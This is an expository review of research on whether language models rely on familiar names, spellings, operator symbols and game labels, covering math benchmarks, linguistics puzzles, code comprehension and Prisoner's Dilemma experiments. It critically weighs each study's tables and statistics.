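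Another rerun in March 2026 tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were not public, so the experimenters had a language model write new ones for 945 questions. Accuracy again fell sharply. They then had GPT-5.5 pick out the clearly irrelevant clauses, and it kept only 117. On those questions, the models lost 0 to 2 points, which could be due to chance.

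Most of the effect therefore seems to come from clauses that a sensible reader might use. But a language model filtered the clauses and may have removed the ones that mislead language models. The rerun also had only 117 questions, so it could have missed a drop of a few points. Some of the 2024 errors were plain mistakes. In one question, Liam buys school supplies, and the task is to work out what he should pay *now* if prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

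### Competition problems under four kinds of name

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, used much harder problems and kept the renaming separate from other changes. Their benchmark, PutnamGAP, contains 1,051 problems from the Putnam Competition, a contest for university students in North America. About three quarters of them ask for a proof. The researchers renamed the variables of every problem in four ways. These are the new names for two quantities in a problem about the shape of a buoy:

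| Kind of name | Volume, originally V | Radius, originally r |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | volume | radius |
| Unrelated | calendar | monument |
| Misleading | surfacearea | perimeterlength |
| Random | mnbvcxza | qzxwvtnp |

A program rejected any new name that the problem already contained, and constants such as π stayed as they were, so these are consistent renamings. The researchers tested 18 models, with these results:

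| | Original | Helpful | Unrelated | Misleading | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 47.6% | 49.5% | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 23.0% | 22.2% | 21.7% | 21.4% |
| Average of all 18 models | 28.3% | 27.5% | 25.6% | 25.4% | 25.1% |

With random names alone, we would see an average drop of about 3 points and could explain it in several ways. The models might remember the original text, they might need meaningful names, or they might make mistakes when copying long strings. The other three versions help separate these explanations:

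- **Memory of the text:** helpful names also change the text wherever a variable appears, but they cost less than 1 point on average. Losing the exact wording therefore explains little of the drop, unless the helpful names also made the problems easier and hid part of the loss.
- **Copying:** "calendar" is easy to copy, but unrelated words did almost as much harm as random strings.
- **Conflicting meanings:** misleading names were no worse than random ones, so there is little sign that a wrong meaning did more harm than no meaning.

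The most likely explanation is that it helps models a little when a variable's name fits the quantity it stands for. The usual letters, such as r for a radius, may help too.

Many individual results changed in ways the averages don't show. Of the problems that models solved in the original version, they failed 30% under helpful names and 36% under random ones. Hao and colleagues call this the capability-loss rate, but it leaves out problems that models solved only after the renaming. Under helpful names, newly failed problems lowered the average score by about 8.5 points, while newly solved ones raised it by nearly 8. Much of the 30% is therefore probably ordinary variation between attempts, since each model tried each version only once. The additional loss under random names is better evidence of the effect of the names themselves.

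A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, may depend on names more. On a sample of 100 problems, its score fell by 3.5 points with helpful names, 4.7 with unrelated names, 8.1 with misleading names and 11.8 with random ones. This order fits the idea that names matter more as they become less helpful. But each comparison used fewer than 90 problems, and only the drop with random names was significant (p = 0.021). That drop would not remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons.

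Hao and colleagues also took renamed problems that four models had failed after solving the originals, and gave the models the opening of an expert's solution. In 90 cases a model succeeded only with this hint, and in 28 cases only without it. The opening of the model's own earlier solution, with the new names filled in, did not reliably help. This suggests that the expert's opening supplied a useful idea and didn't just show the model how to write with the new names.

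### When the new version is harder

PutnamGAP's fifth version of each problem changes the mathematical setting but is meant to keep the plan of the proof. The average score on this version was 18.3%, 10 points lower than on the original. Hao and colleagues conclude that carrying a plan into a new setting is the main weakness of current models.

The buoy problem shows why this drop is hard to interpret. In the original, the buoy's best ratio of height to radius is (2/5)√5. The new version changes the number of cones and the painted area. If x is the new ratio, the solver now has to find the positive solution of

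15x³ − 32x² + 96x − 128 = 0,

which is about 1.552. The outline of the proof is the same, but the algebra is messier, so a solver who understood the plan perfectly would be more likely to make a mistake.

Hao and colleagues tested this explanation by asking another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to compare the difficulty of each pair of problems without telling it which was the original. It rated the new version as harder in 487 pairs, easier in 27 and equally hard in 537. On the pairs rated equally hard, the average score fell from 21.5% to 18.1%. That 3.4-point drop is about a third of the overall drop, but no kind of renaming lowered scores on the same problems by more than 2 points.

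Changed difficulty therefore seems to explain much of the 10-point drop. It may not explain all of it, but a language model's rating is a rough measure, and some pairs that it rated equal may not have been. The new numbers in *GSM-Symbolic* may also change how hard the problems are. Consistent renaming is less likely to do so because it leaves the mathematics unchanged, though a renamed problem can still be harder to read.

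### Languages with a new spelling

The Linguistics Olympiad is a contest for school students. A typical problem gives some sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. A model that already knows the language can skip the reasoning. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by changing the spelling of 82 problems from the British contest. The benchmark has up to six new spellings of each problem and 1,203 questions in total.

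Swapping letters at random could destroy the pattern that the solver needs to find. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" changes with the last vowel of the word. It is *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u. The table shows two ways of changing the vowels:

| | Turkish | e and i trade places with o and u | Only e and o trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| House → without a house | ev → evsiz | ov → ovsuz | ov → ovsiz |
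| Salt → without salt | tuz → tuzsuz | tiz → tizsiz | tuz → tuzsuz |

In the middle column, o and u still take the same ending, and so do e and i. In the last column, o and u take different endings, although speakers round their lips for both. A solver who expected similar sounds to behave alike would find the last version much harder. Experts therefore wrote separate rules for each problem to preserve these relations between sounds. They also removed the names of languages and places, but kept loanwords and English-looking words that might help a solver.

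Khouja and colleagues report that the best models' scores fell from about 59% with the original spelling to 48% with new ones. Several results suggest that the models' knowledge of the languages had raised the original scores. GPT-4o got 8% of the original answers right without the example sentences. It could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh, for instance. With new spellings, it got only 2% right. Among the harder problems, the drop was also larger for languages with more speakers, and it reached 59 points on a Japanese problem and a Finnish one.

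Memorised answers can't fully explain the drop in scores. The researchers obtained five problems from the 2025 contest before they appeared online, so the models could not have memorised the answers. With new spellings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score still fell from 25% to 20% and GPT-4o's from 16% to 9%, though five problems are too few for a precise estimate.

### Do people find the new spelling harder?

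Khouja and colleagues also ran a human control, which most renaming studies lack. They gave each of 172 people who spoke only English one of six fairly easy problems, randomly assigning the original or the new spelling. The average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the new one. The 5.7-point difference was borderline significant (p = 0.04 in one test and 0.06 in another).

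These people almost certainly did not know the languages, which included Warlpiri and Kabyle, so the new spellings can't have caused most of the difference by hiding words they knew. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar look of the words may have discouraged people. Knowing English may also have helped a little with the original spellings, since two of the languages, Umbrian and Ligurian, share some roots with English.

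The paper gives two different figures for the models' average drop on the same six problems, 8.6 points and 12.8 points. It also reports that reasoning models dropped less than other models and about as much as people, but gives no separate figure for them. The drop on these problems is therefore not evidence that reasoning models depend on familiar spelling more than people do. The much larger drops on Japanese and Finnish are better evidence that the models used prior knowledge, though no people attempted those problems.

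A model can sensibly use its knowledge of Japanese to solve a problem about Japanese, but its score on the original problem is then a poor measure of how well it can work out the rules of an unknown language.

### How a new spelling changes the tokens

A new spelling also changes how text is split into tokens, the units a model reads. The tokenizer keeps common sequences of letters whole and breaks rare ones into smaller pieces. For example, it might split *evsiz* into a word and its ending but cut *ovsuz* in the wrong place. The model would then have to identify the ending from pieces that don't match it, which is an auxiliary demand.

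Khouja and colleagues tested this on one multilingual model, Aya-23-35B, by forcing it to process the foreign words letter by letter:

| How the foreign words reach the model | Original spelling | New spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| A dash between all letters | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% |

Splitting the words into letters slightly lowered the scores on the new spellings. It should have raised them if badly placed token boundaries were the main obstacle, so the researchers conclude that tokenisation alone does not explain the drop.

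Tokenisation may explain more of the results than this suggests. With dashes, the original spelling's advantage shrank from 3.7 points to 0.6. The model may rely on familiar tokens to access what it knows about a language, in which case the experiment can't separate the effect of tokens from that of knowledge. The scores are also very low, and the altered formats produced more unreadable answers, so a stronger model would give a better test.

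### Proofs with random names

The school and Putnam problems kept the names of familiar operations. Those names can also be changed in the Natural Number Game, a teaching game in which players build up arithmetic from a few axioms, starting with facts such as 0 + n = n. Players write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) renamed every definition, operator, axiom and theorem in the game's 68 problems. The prompt listed the renamed axioms and earlier theorems, so a model could find a proof without recognising addition.

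Li scrambled the names to five different degrees, from a few changed characters to random strings, and gave five models five attempts at each version. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became significantly less accurate, but DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which all write out long reasoning, did not. Li's description of their accuracy as unchanged is slightly too strong, because GPT-5's result was close to the usual significance threshold (p = 0.086) and five runs per version could miss a small drop.

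The models could have recognised ordinary arithmetic from its structure, as Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised planning puzzles. Li found no attempts to translate the random names back and no mention of the familiar theory, though a model might make the connection without writing it down. Either way, the reasoning models did not need the usual names to produce proofs that passed the computer's check. Hao and colleagues also note that the best models now reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems each year. Even if familiar names still help, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models can only repeat solution steps from their training data.

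All five models took significantly longer with the scrambled names. Li attributes this to a more intensive search for the proof. Tokenisation could explain part of the delay, because a random string usually breaks into more tokens than a word like "add", and the model has to write it out each time the proof uses it. Li measured the time between sending a question and receiving the answer, so the results can't separate extra reasoning from extra time spent reading and writing longer names.

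## Computer programs with renamed variables and redefined operators

Li's renamed proofs were programs, and the computer accepted them whatever names they used. Most names in everyday software are just as free to change. Here is a five-line function in the programming language Python:

```
def total_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total
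```

It starts at zero, adds each price in turn and returns the sum. This is the same function with neutral labels:

```
def f1(v1):
    v2 = 0
    for v3 in v1:
        v2 = v2 + v3
    return v2
```

And this is the function with misleading labels:

```
def highest_price(prices):
    highest = 0
    for price in prices:
        highest = highest + price
    return highest
```

Given the numbers 2, 5 and 3, all three versions return 10. Python uses these names only to find the values stored under them, so it does the same calculation each time. A person may need longer to understand the neutral version, and someone who trusts the names in the last version would expect 5.

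In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science students to predict what short functions would return. The students were right 40% of the time with the original names, 39% with neutral ones and 38% with misleading ones. They averaged 140 seconds on unaltered code and about a minute more on altered code, some of which had changes other than new names. The study probably understates how much names help, because even in the "original" code, every function's own name, the most informative one, was replaced with "myFunct". With neutral names, accuracy fell from 43% to 21% in JavaScript but rose from 38% to 53% in Python. Each figure comes from only 47 to 67 answers, so the rise in Python could be due to chance.

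Programmers also choose misleading names by accident. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment in which Avidan and Feitelson showed people real functions with either the original variable names or the letters a, b and c. They found that some of the original names were worse than the letters.

### Summarising a program and predicting its output

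*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on summarising programs and predicting their output. The programs came from ClassEval, a benchmark that resembles everyday software, and LiveCodeBench, which uses solutions to programming contests.

Renaming made the summaries of ClassEval programs much worse. GPT-4o's score fell from 87 to 59 out of 100, and the other three models lost between 11 and 20 points. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code, but after the renaming it only described how the program updated a grid. On the contest programs, three models lost 3 to 6 points and one gained slightly. Variable names in those programs are typically two characters long, so renaming them removed little information.

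These drops don't show that the models misunderstood the code. "Adds up a list of numbers" is a complete and accurate summary of the neutral function above, but it would lose marks against a reference summary that mentions prices. Only the original names showed that the numbers were prices. The names a programmer chooses are legitimate evidence of what a program is for, and renaming removes that evidence.

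Predicting the output is a cleaner test because the code and the input fully determine the answer. Le and colleagues used 37 complicated ClassEval programs and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and ran each five times. These are the average scores of the four models:

| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 90% |
| Numbered placeholders, such as var1 | 81% | 83% |
| Strings that look alike | 76% | 76% |
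| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 83% | 81% |
| Misleading, such as compute_max for a sum | 81% | 87% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks reward memorised naming patterns more than real reasoning about programs. The table only partly supports this. If models relied mainly on what names mean, misleading names should have done the most harm, but on the contest programs they did the least. Look-alike strings did the most harm, and telling them apart is an auxiliary demand. The ClassEval figures are also imprecise because each program accounts for 2.7 points. A larger study, *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), also found lower accuracy on 3,300 Java cases, but renaming was only one of four kinds of change it tested.

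Le and colleagues got better evidence of memorisation by giving the programs new inputs and counting how often a model predicted the output for the old input. On the contest programs, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did it 9, 5 and 3 times. Familiar names therefore seem to have helped these two models recall a stored answer. DeepSeek V3 never made this mistake on the contest programs, so there is no sign that its 99% score with the original names came from recall.

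### Names borrowed from another program

A model may give a worse answer after renaming because it relied on the old names or because it followed the new ones. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by giving each program either neutral labels or the names from an unrelated program, which they called the donor.

They first made sure that the renamed programs still did the same thing. They converted each version into a syntax tree, a diagram of the program's structure, and required the trees to be identical except for the new names. They left unchanged any names that could affect how a program runs, such as those it looks up while running, and any names defined outside the code shown to the model.

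The models then had to choose which of two descriptions fitted the code. One was correct, and the other described the donor program.

| | Original names | Neutral labels | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 76% |

Three of the models did as well or almost as well with neutral labels as with the original names, so the rest of the code gave them enough information to choose correctly. With the donor's names, they chose the donor's description 21 to 27% of the time. This is clear evidence of a mistake, because the names overrode information the models could use. All four models are several years old, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones.

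The effect nearly disappeared in an easier task, in which three models had to identify what type of data a variable held, such as a number or a list. Shen and colleagues chose 317 variables whose type was clear from the nearby code and changed only their names. Accuracy changed by at most about 3 points and sometimes rose.

They also tried shuffling, which keeps all of a program's names but exchanges them, so that "mean" might become "total" and "total" become "mean". If the exchange is consistent, the program still works. GPT-3.5 then wrote one-sentence summaries, which the researchers scored by how much wording they shared with a reference:

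| Version of the program | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 18.8 |
| Names exchanged consistently | 16.9 |
| Neutral labels | 15.0 |
| Every word and symbol in random order | 15.0 |

The last version is no longer a working program, yet summaries of it scored as well as summaries of an intact program with neutral labels. A model could get this score by mentioning the right topic without working out what the code does.

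Shen and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-3.5 treats a program as an unordered collection of words, because they saw only the model's outputs, and different internal processes could produce the same summaries. They offer the strong associations that models learn in training only as a possible explanation.

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) trained classifiers to identify a variable's role from a model's internal vectors. After neutral renaming, the classifiers still ranked a variable with a given role above one without it about 88% of the time, at most 1.7 points less than before. A classifier given only the names fell from 60% to 49%, about the level of guessing. The vectors therefore still contained information about the variable's role, though this doesn't show that the model used it.

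### Swapping plus and minus

Programmers choose variable names, but + has a fixed meaning in most code that models are trained on. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could ignore that meaning. They gave 11 models the complete formal rules of a small programming language and asked for the final value of every variable in a program. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar operators, such as + and −. In another, they replaced the operators and keywords with letters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script.

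Here is a small program in each version, with ★ and ◆ standing in for the unfamiliar letters:

| Ordinary | Swapped | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| a = 10 | a = 10 | a = 10 |
| b = 3 | b = 3 | b = 3 |
| c = a + b | c = a − b | c = a ★ b |
| d = c − 2 | d = c + 2 | d = c ◆ 2 |

Under the rules of the swapped version, − adds and + subtracts. A solver who follows them finds that c is 10 plus 3, or 13, and d is 13 minus 2, or 11. A solver who reads the symbols as usual gets 7 and 9. In the unfamiliar version, ★ adds and ◆ subtracts, so the correct values are again 13 and 11.

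All three columns describe the same calculation, so this is a consistent renaming of the operators. Thimmaiah and colleagues seem to have built their test this way, since their prompt has a slot for whichever symbol means "add". If they had kept the program's text and changed only the rules, c would be 7, and the swap would be an altered convention, like counting in base 9.

These are some of the results on 162 programs written by people:

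| | Ordinary | Swapped | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |

The two changes test different abilities. An unfamiliar letter has no usual meaning to ignore, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the model needed familiar symbols to apply the rules reliably. A swapped operator has a strong usual meaning, which the model must ignore to avoid a specific wrong answer. QwQ-32B could apply the rules to unfamiliar letters in most programs but almost never when the symbols were swapped, so its main difficulty was ignoring the usual meanings. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reported that larger models did worse when names were swapped in Python, but here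 Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, was barely affected.

Misreading the rules doesn't explain the failures well. In a multiple-choice check, most models matched the rules to plain-language descriptions almost perfectly in all three versions. GPT-4o-mini also did no better when Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the unfamiliar letters, which break into more tokens than ordinary operators, with single-token symbols. This is limited evidence against tokenization as the cause, because the model was already getting most of the programs wrong.

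The notation of the rules affected the scores. The table gives results for rules that break a calculation into very small steps. With a coarser notation called K, QwQ-32B's score on the swapped programs rose from 7% to 71%. The small-step rules define addition with the ordinary plus sign, while K writes it as "+Int", which may make it easier to keep the program's symbols apart from their new meanings. But o3-mini's score fell from 63% to 41% with K, so this can't be the whole explanation.

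Longer programs were harder for every model. On computer-generated programs, typically about 800 lines long, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 69% to 39% with swapped operators and to 47% with unfamiliar letters.

A follow-up study seems to contradict the finding that swaps are harder. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it broke. On programs written by people, scores fell by a median of 19 points with swapped operators and 32 with unfamiliar symbols.

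The design of the task probably explains much of the reversal. The task had equal numbers of working programs and programs with each of five errors. Only one of these errors, division by zero, involved a swapped symbol. A model that ignored the swap could still identify the other four, so it would lose only about a sixth of its score, or 17 points. The three strongest models lost between 18 and 27 points, so they may hardly have followed the new definitions at all. The unfamiliar symbols had a wider effect because they also replaced the keywords "break" and "continue", which two of the other errors depend on.

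### When to trust a name

A function's name is good evidence of what it should return when the rest of the code doesn't make that clear. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 had to finish a function that originally calculated the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. After shuffling, the function was named "mean", and its first line calculated the mean of the numbers. GPT-3.5 returned that value, which was scored as wrong. But the model had no description of the function's purpose, so the name was strong evidence, and a human programmer might well have done the same.

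Training a model to ignore names can also make it worse when the names are accurate. Shen and colleagues trained a small model, CodeT5, on programs with neutral labels. Its summary score on programs with misleading names rose from 11.7 to 15.0, but its score on programs with their original names fell from 22.6 to 20.9.

Relying on a name is an error when the code is enough to determine the answer. For example, someone might predict that highest_price will return 5 for the numbers 2, 5 and 3 when its code returns a different number. Neutral labels can show whether a model can answer from the code alone, and misleading labels can then show whether it follows a name instead of the code.

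The misleading name is still useful to a reviewer because it suggests that the programmer may have wanted the highest price and written the wrong calculation. A good summary would therefore say that the function returns the sum and point out that its name suggests a maximum.

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) studied how Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructs readable programs from deliberately disguised code. The model kept names that were plausible but wrong, so a person reading the reconstructed program could mistake them for evidence of what it does.

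## The Prisoner's Dilemma without the words Cooperate and Defect

Most of the tasks so far had answers that an experimenter could mark right or wrong. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model reveals something closer to a preference. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice, and score points:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 3, the other gets 3 | You get 0, the other gets 5 |
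| **You defect** | You get 5, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting earns you more points either way, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. But they would each do better if both cooperated.

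When the game is repeated, a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. If both players know which round is the last, each does better by defecting in that round, and working backward, strictly rational players would defect in every earlier round too. If they don't know, steady cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

Language models often cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They may choose that action for its outcome or for its label, an approving word that often appears in writing about the game. An experimenter can test this by giving the two actions neutral labels and keeping the points the same.

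### The label ladder

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play 50 rounds against copies of themselves. The prompt told each model to maximise its own total over many rounds and asked for a one-word answer. The researchers then changed the prompt in steps:

1. They removed a hint that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium.
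2. They removed the game's name and called it a two-player decision task.
3. They doubled every payoff and added 1, which leaves the incentives the same.
4. They replaced Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square.

The table shows how often the first player cooperated:

| Prompt | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
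| No hint | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No hint or name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated in 89 to 100% of rounds with the words Cooperate and Defect, and in 36 to 52% without them. Removing the words therefore had a large effect, but it did not make the models defect consistently. Rates this close to half suggest that the models had no settled preference between Circle and Square. The rates also varied widely between runs, and each is an average of only three to five runs.

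When the researchers turned off the randomness in the model's word choice, Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in every round, even with Circle and Square. It may simply have been repeating its earlier moves. In tests with neutral labels, Llama-3 8B favoured whichever action the history repeated. If a larger model has the same tendency, one cooperative opening could lead to 50 cooperative rounds.

Llama-3 8B defected in 98% of rounds when the game was named, which made it the only model that seemed to follow the payoffs. It cooperated about half the time once the name was removed, and always after the rescaling, although defecting still gave a higher payoff in any single round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that it defected because it recognised the famous game, and the results in the table support this.

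The paper also tested the models on 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. In the six that were social dilemmas, the larger models cooperated in 0 to 39% of rounds. Across all 48, Qwen2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of games and Llama-3 70B in none. This weakens the paper's claim that a word-triggered mechanism, "rather than missing competence", keeps models from playing the equilibrium, because the models still usually failed to find it without the words.

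Even when the prompt said Cooperate and Defect, the larger models did not cooperate unconditionally. Against Llama-3 8B, which defected, they cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds. When a model played a copy of itself, each player earned 150 points if both always cooperated and 50 if both always defected, so cooperating was also a good way to follow the instruction.

### A late shift inside the model

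The researchers used the logit lens to see how the words affected the choice. It converts the vector at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. The prompts contained invented histories in which both players had always defected.

In Llama-3 8B, the first 24 of 32 layers favoured Defect. The probability of Cooperate then rose to 95% near the end and dropped to 39% in the final layer. Llama-3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B showed a similar late rise, to 97%, but ended at 82% and 59% respectively. When the actions were labelled Circle and Square, the late rise disappeared in Llama-3 8B, and the probability of the cooperative action ended at 15%.

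The rise was even stronger in the base version of Llama-3 8B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so the rise probably comes from the model's pretraining text rather than from later training to be helpful.

The researchers also tested cause and effect in Llama-3 8B. By adjusting the vector at one layer along a single direction, they could move the probability of Cooperate anywhere from 0 to about 93%. That direction clearly influences the choice, but two results make it doubtful that it stands for cooperation:

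- **It was hard to find again.** The same extraction method, applied to new prompts, produced an unrelated direction that had little effect when adjusted in the same way.
- **It had the wrong effect in another game.** In the Stag Hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but either can safely hunt a hare alone. Pushing the model in the "cooperative" direction made it choose the hare more often.

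Of the three models, Llama-3 70B had the highest final probability of cooperating, but it defected almost every time when it reasoned step by step. This contradicts the paper's claim that the final probabilities match how the models behave with reasoning.

That result also limits the main finding, which comes from one-word answers. With step-by-step reasoning, the two Qwen models cooperated in at most about 22% of rounds on average, even though the prompt still used the word Cooperate. But this prompt also contained the hint about mutual defection, so the models may have worked out the payoffs or just followed the hint.

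### When "cooperate" is the selfish choice

A more direct test swaps the two names, so that "cooperate" labels the selfish action. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, using years in prison as the payoffs. After the swap, a player who "cooperates" while the other "defects" goes free, and the other serves five years. Each player serves three years if both "cooperate" and one year if both "defect".

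This is a consistent renaming, so a model that follows the payoffs should choose the mutually beneficial action equally often in both versions. Ong ran each version 20 times and recorded only the first round. These are the shares of runs in which the models, reasoning step by step, chose that action:

| Prompt | GPT-4o, usual → swapped | Mistral-Nemo, usual → swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Game named, "cooperate" and "defect" | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
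| Game not named, same words | 100% → 35% | 90% → 15% |
| Actions called X and Y | 95% → 100% | 89% → 75% |

In the first row, both models chose the word "cooperate" every time, regardless of how that choice affected the other player. In one published example that left out the game's name, GPT-4o correctly stated what would happen if both players made the same choice, but still assumed that a lone defector would go free, as in the ordinary game.

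When the actions were labeled X and Y, both models mostly chose the mutually beneficial one in both versions, so they could follow the payoffs and cooperate without seeing the word "Cooperate". The neutral prompt also replaced prison with lost dollars, so the labels were not the only change. Both models are old and the samples are small, but a change from 100% to 0% is far too large to be chance.

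### What people do with a name

The word "cooperate" can also be useful information, as a function's name is evidence of what its code is for. It may suggest what the experimenter wants or what another player who sees the same word is likely to do.

People respond to such cues. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American students, and Israeli pilots and their instructors, play the same Prisoner's Dilemma under the name Wall Street Game or Community Game. Players cooperated more under the Community name, as Mitchell Hamline's *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024) summarises. The effect was far larger than people who tried to predict the players' choices had expected.

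A game's name seems to affect behavior largely by changing what players expect of each other. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players took turns in a repeated game and contributed *more* when it was named after Wall Street. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the players' beliefs, including what they expected others to do.

The closest human counterpart to the label ladder is *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021). Some participants chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat", and others between "A" and "B". The moral labels did not increase cooperation in the first experiment, where the 98 participants could pay to punish their partners but faced no punishment themselves. The labels did increase cooperation in a second experiment, where partners punished cheating. The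 paper also describes an early study in which people cooperated less when the actions were called "cooperation" and "competition" instead of letters, possibly because the words made the payoffs easier to understand.

The argument that the word is useful information fits the label ladder fairly well. Two copies of a model see the same word, and both do better if they treat it as a signal to cooperate. The argument doesn't fit Ong's swapped game, where two players who follow the word each serve three years instead of one. The rules in the prompt are enough to show that the word is a bad guide, so relying on it is a mistake.

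### Friends, executives and larger penalties

A new story can affect a model's choice even more than a new name for the game affects people's. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, presented the same payoffs as a meeting between two chief executives or a chat between two friends, with 300 runs of each. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, later estimated the cooperation rates from the published charts:

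| | Executives | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3% | 91% |

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define two descriptions as equivalent if they offer the same actions and payoffs, apart from a known change of labels. GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 fail badly at treating equivalent descriptions alike. GPT-3.5 looks more robust only because it usually defected in both stories.

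People usually care about their friends and expect to see them again, which matters here but is missing from the definition. GPT-4 gave the long-term relationship as a reason to cooperate, though Lorè and Heydari object that the rules it received contradicted this reason. Even so, "friend" changes the meaning of the situation and "Circle" does not, so the shift is only weak evidence that GPT-4 was responding to a surface cue.

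Rescaling the payoffs is closer to a pure change of notation. If players care only about points, multiplying every payoff by 10 doesn't change the best choice, just as converting metres to centimetres doesn't change a distance. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, in 10,000 ten-round games. They called the actions Option A and Option B, stated the payoffs as penalties, and scaled them by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially with the factor, often in opposite directions for different models.

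Some of this could be reasonable, since people may also take a large penalty more seriously than a tiny one. But when no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative", which is harder to defend.

One possible explanation is that the models sometimes read small penalties as rewards. The basic penalties are 2 each if both players choose B and 6 each if both choose A. If they choose differently, the player who chose A gets 0 and the one who chose B gets 10. If these numbers were rewards, a selfish player would choose B, because 10 is more than 6 and 2 is more than 0, while two cooperative players would choose A. Since B counts as cooperation in the study, this misreading would produce exactly the reversal it found. The Arabic and Chinese prompts made the mistake easier, because they listed penalties but included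 an instruction to maximise a reward.

### Frontier and reasoning models

Several recent studies use only neutral labels. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the actions Blue and Yellow to reduce framing effects. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) gave 25 models random pairs of letters, such as J and F, with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and told them that the game would last ten rounds.

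Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, so strong models can cooperate without seeing the word "cooperate". Claude also responded to its opponent's moves, cooperating in 93% of rounds after the opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after the opponent had defected. In the last round, where defecting can no longer provoke retaliation, Claude still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds but never in the last.

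The models may still have supplied the old words themselves. In the replies that Affonso quotes, they write about whether to "cooperate" or "defect", although the prompt used only letters. Because of this re-identification, a neutral prompt doesn't fully remove the influence of the familiar vocabulary.

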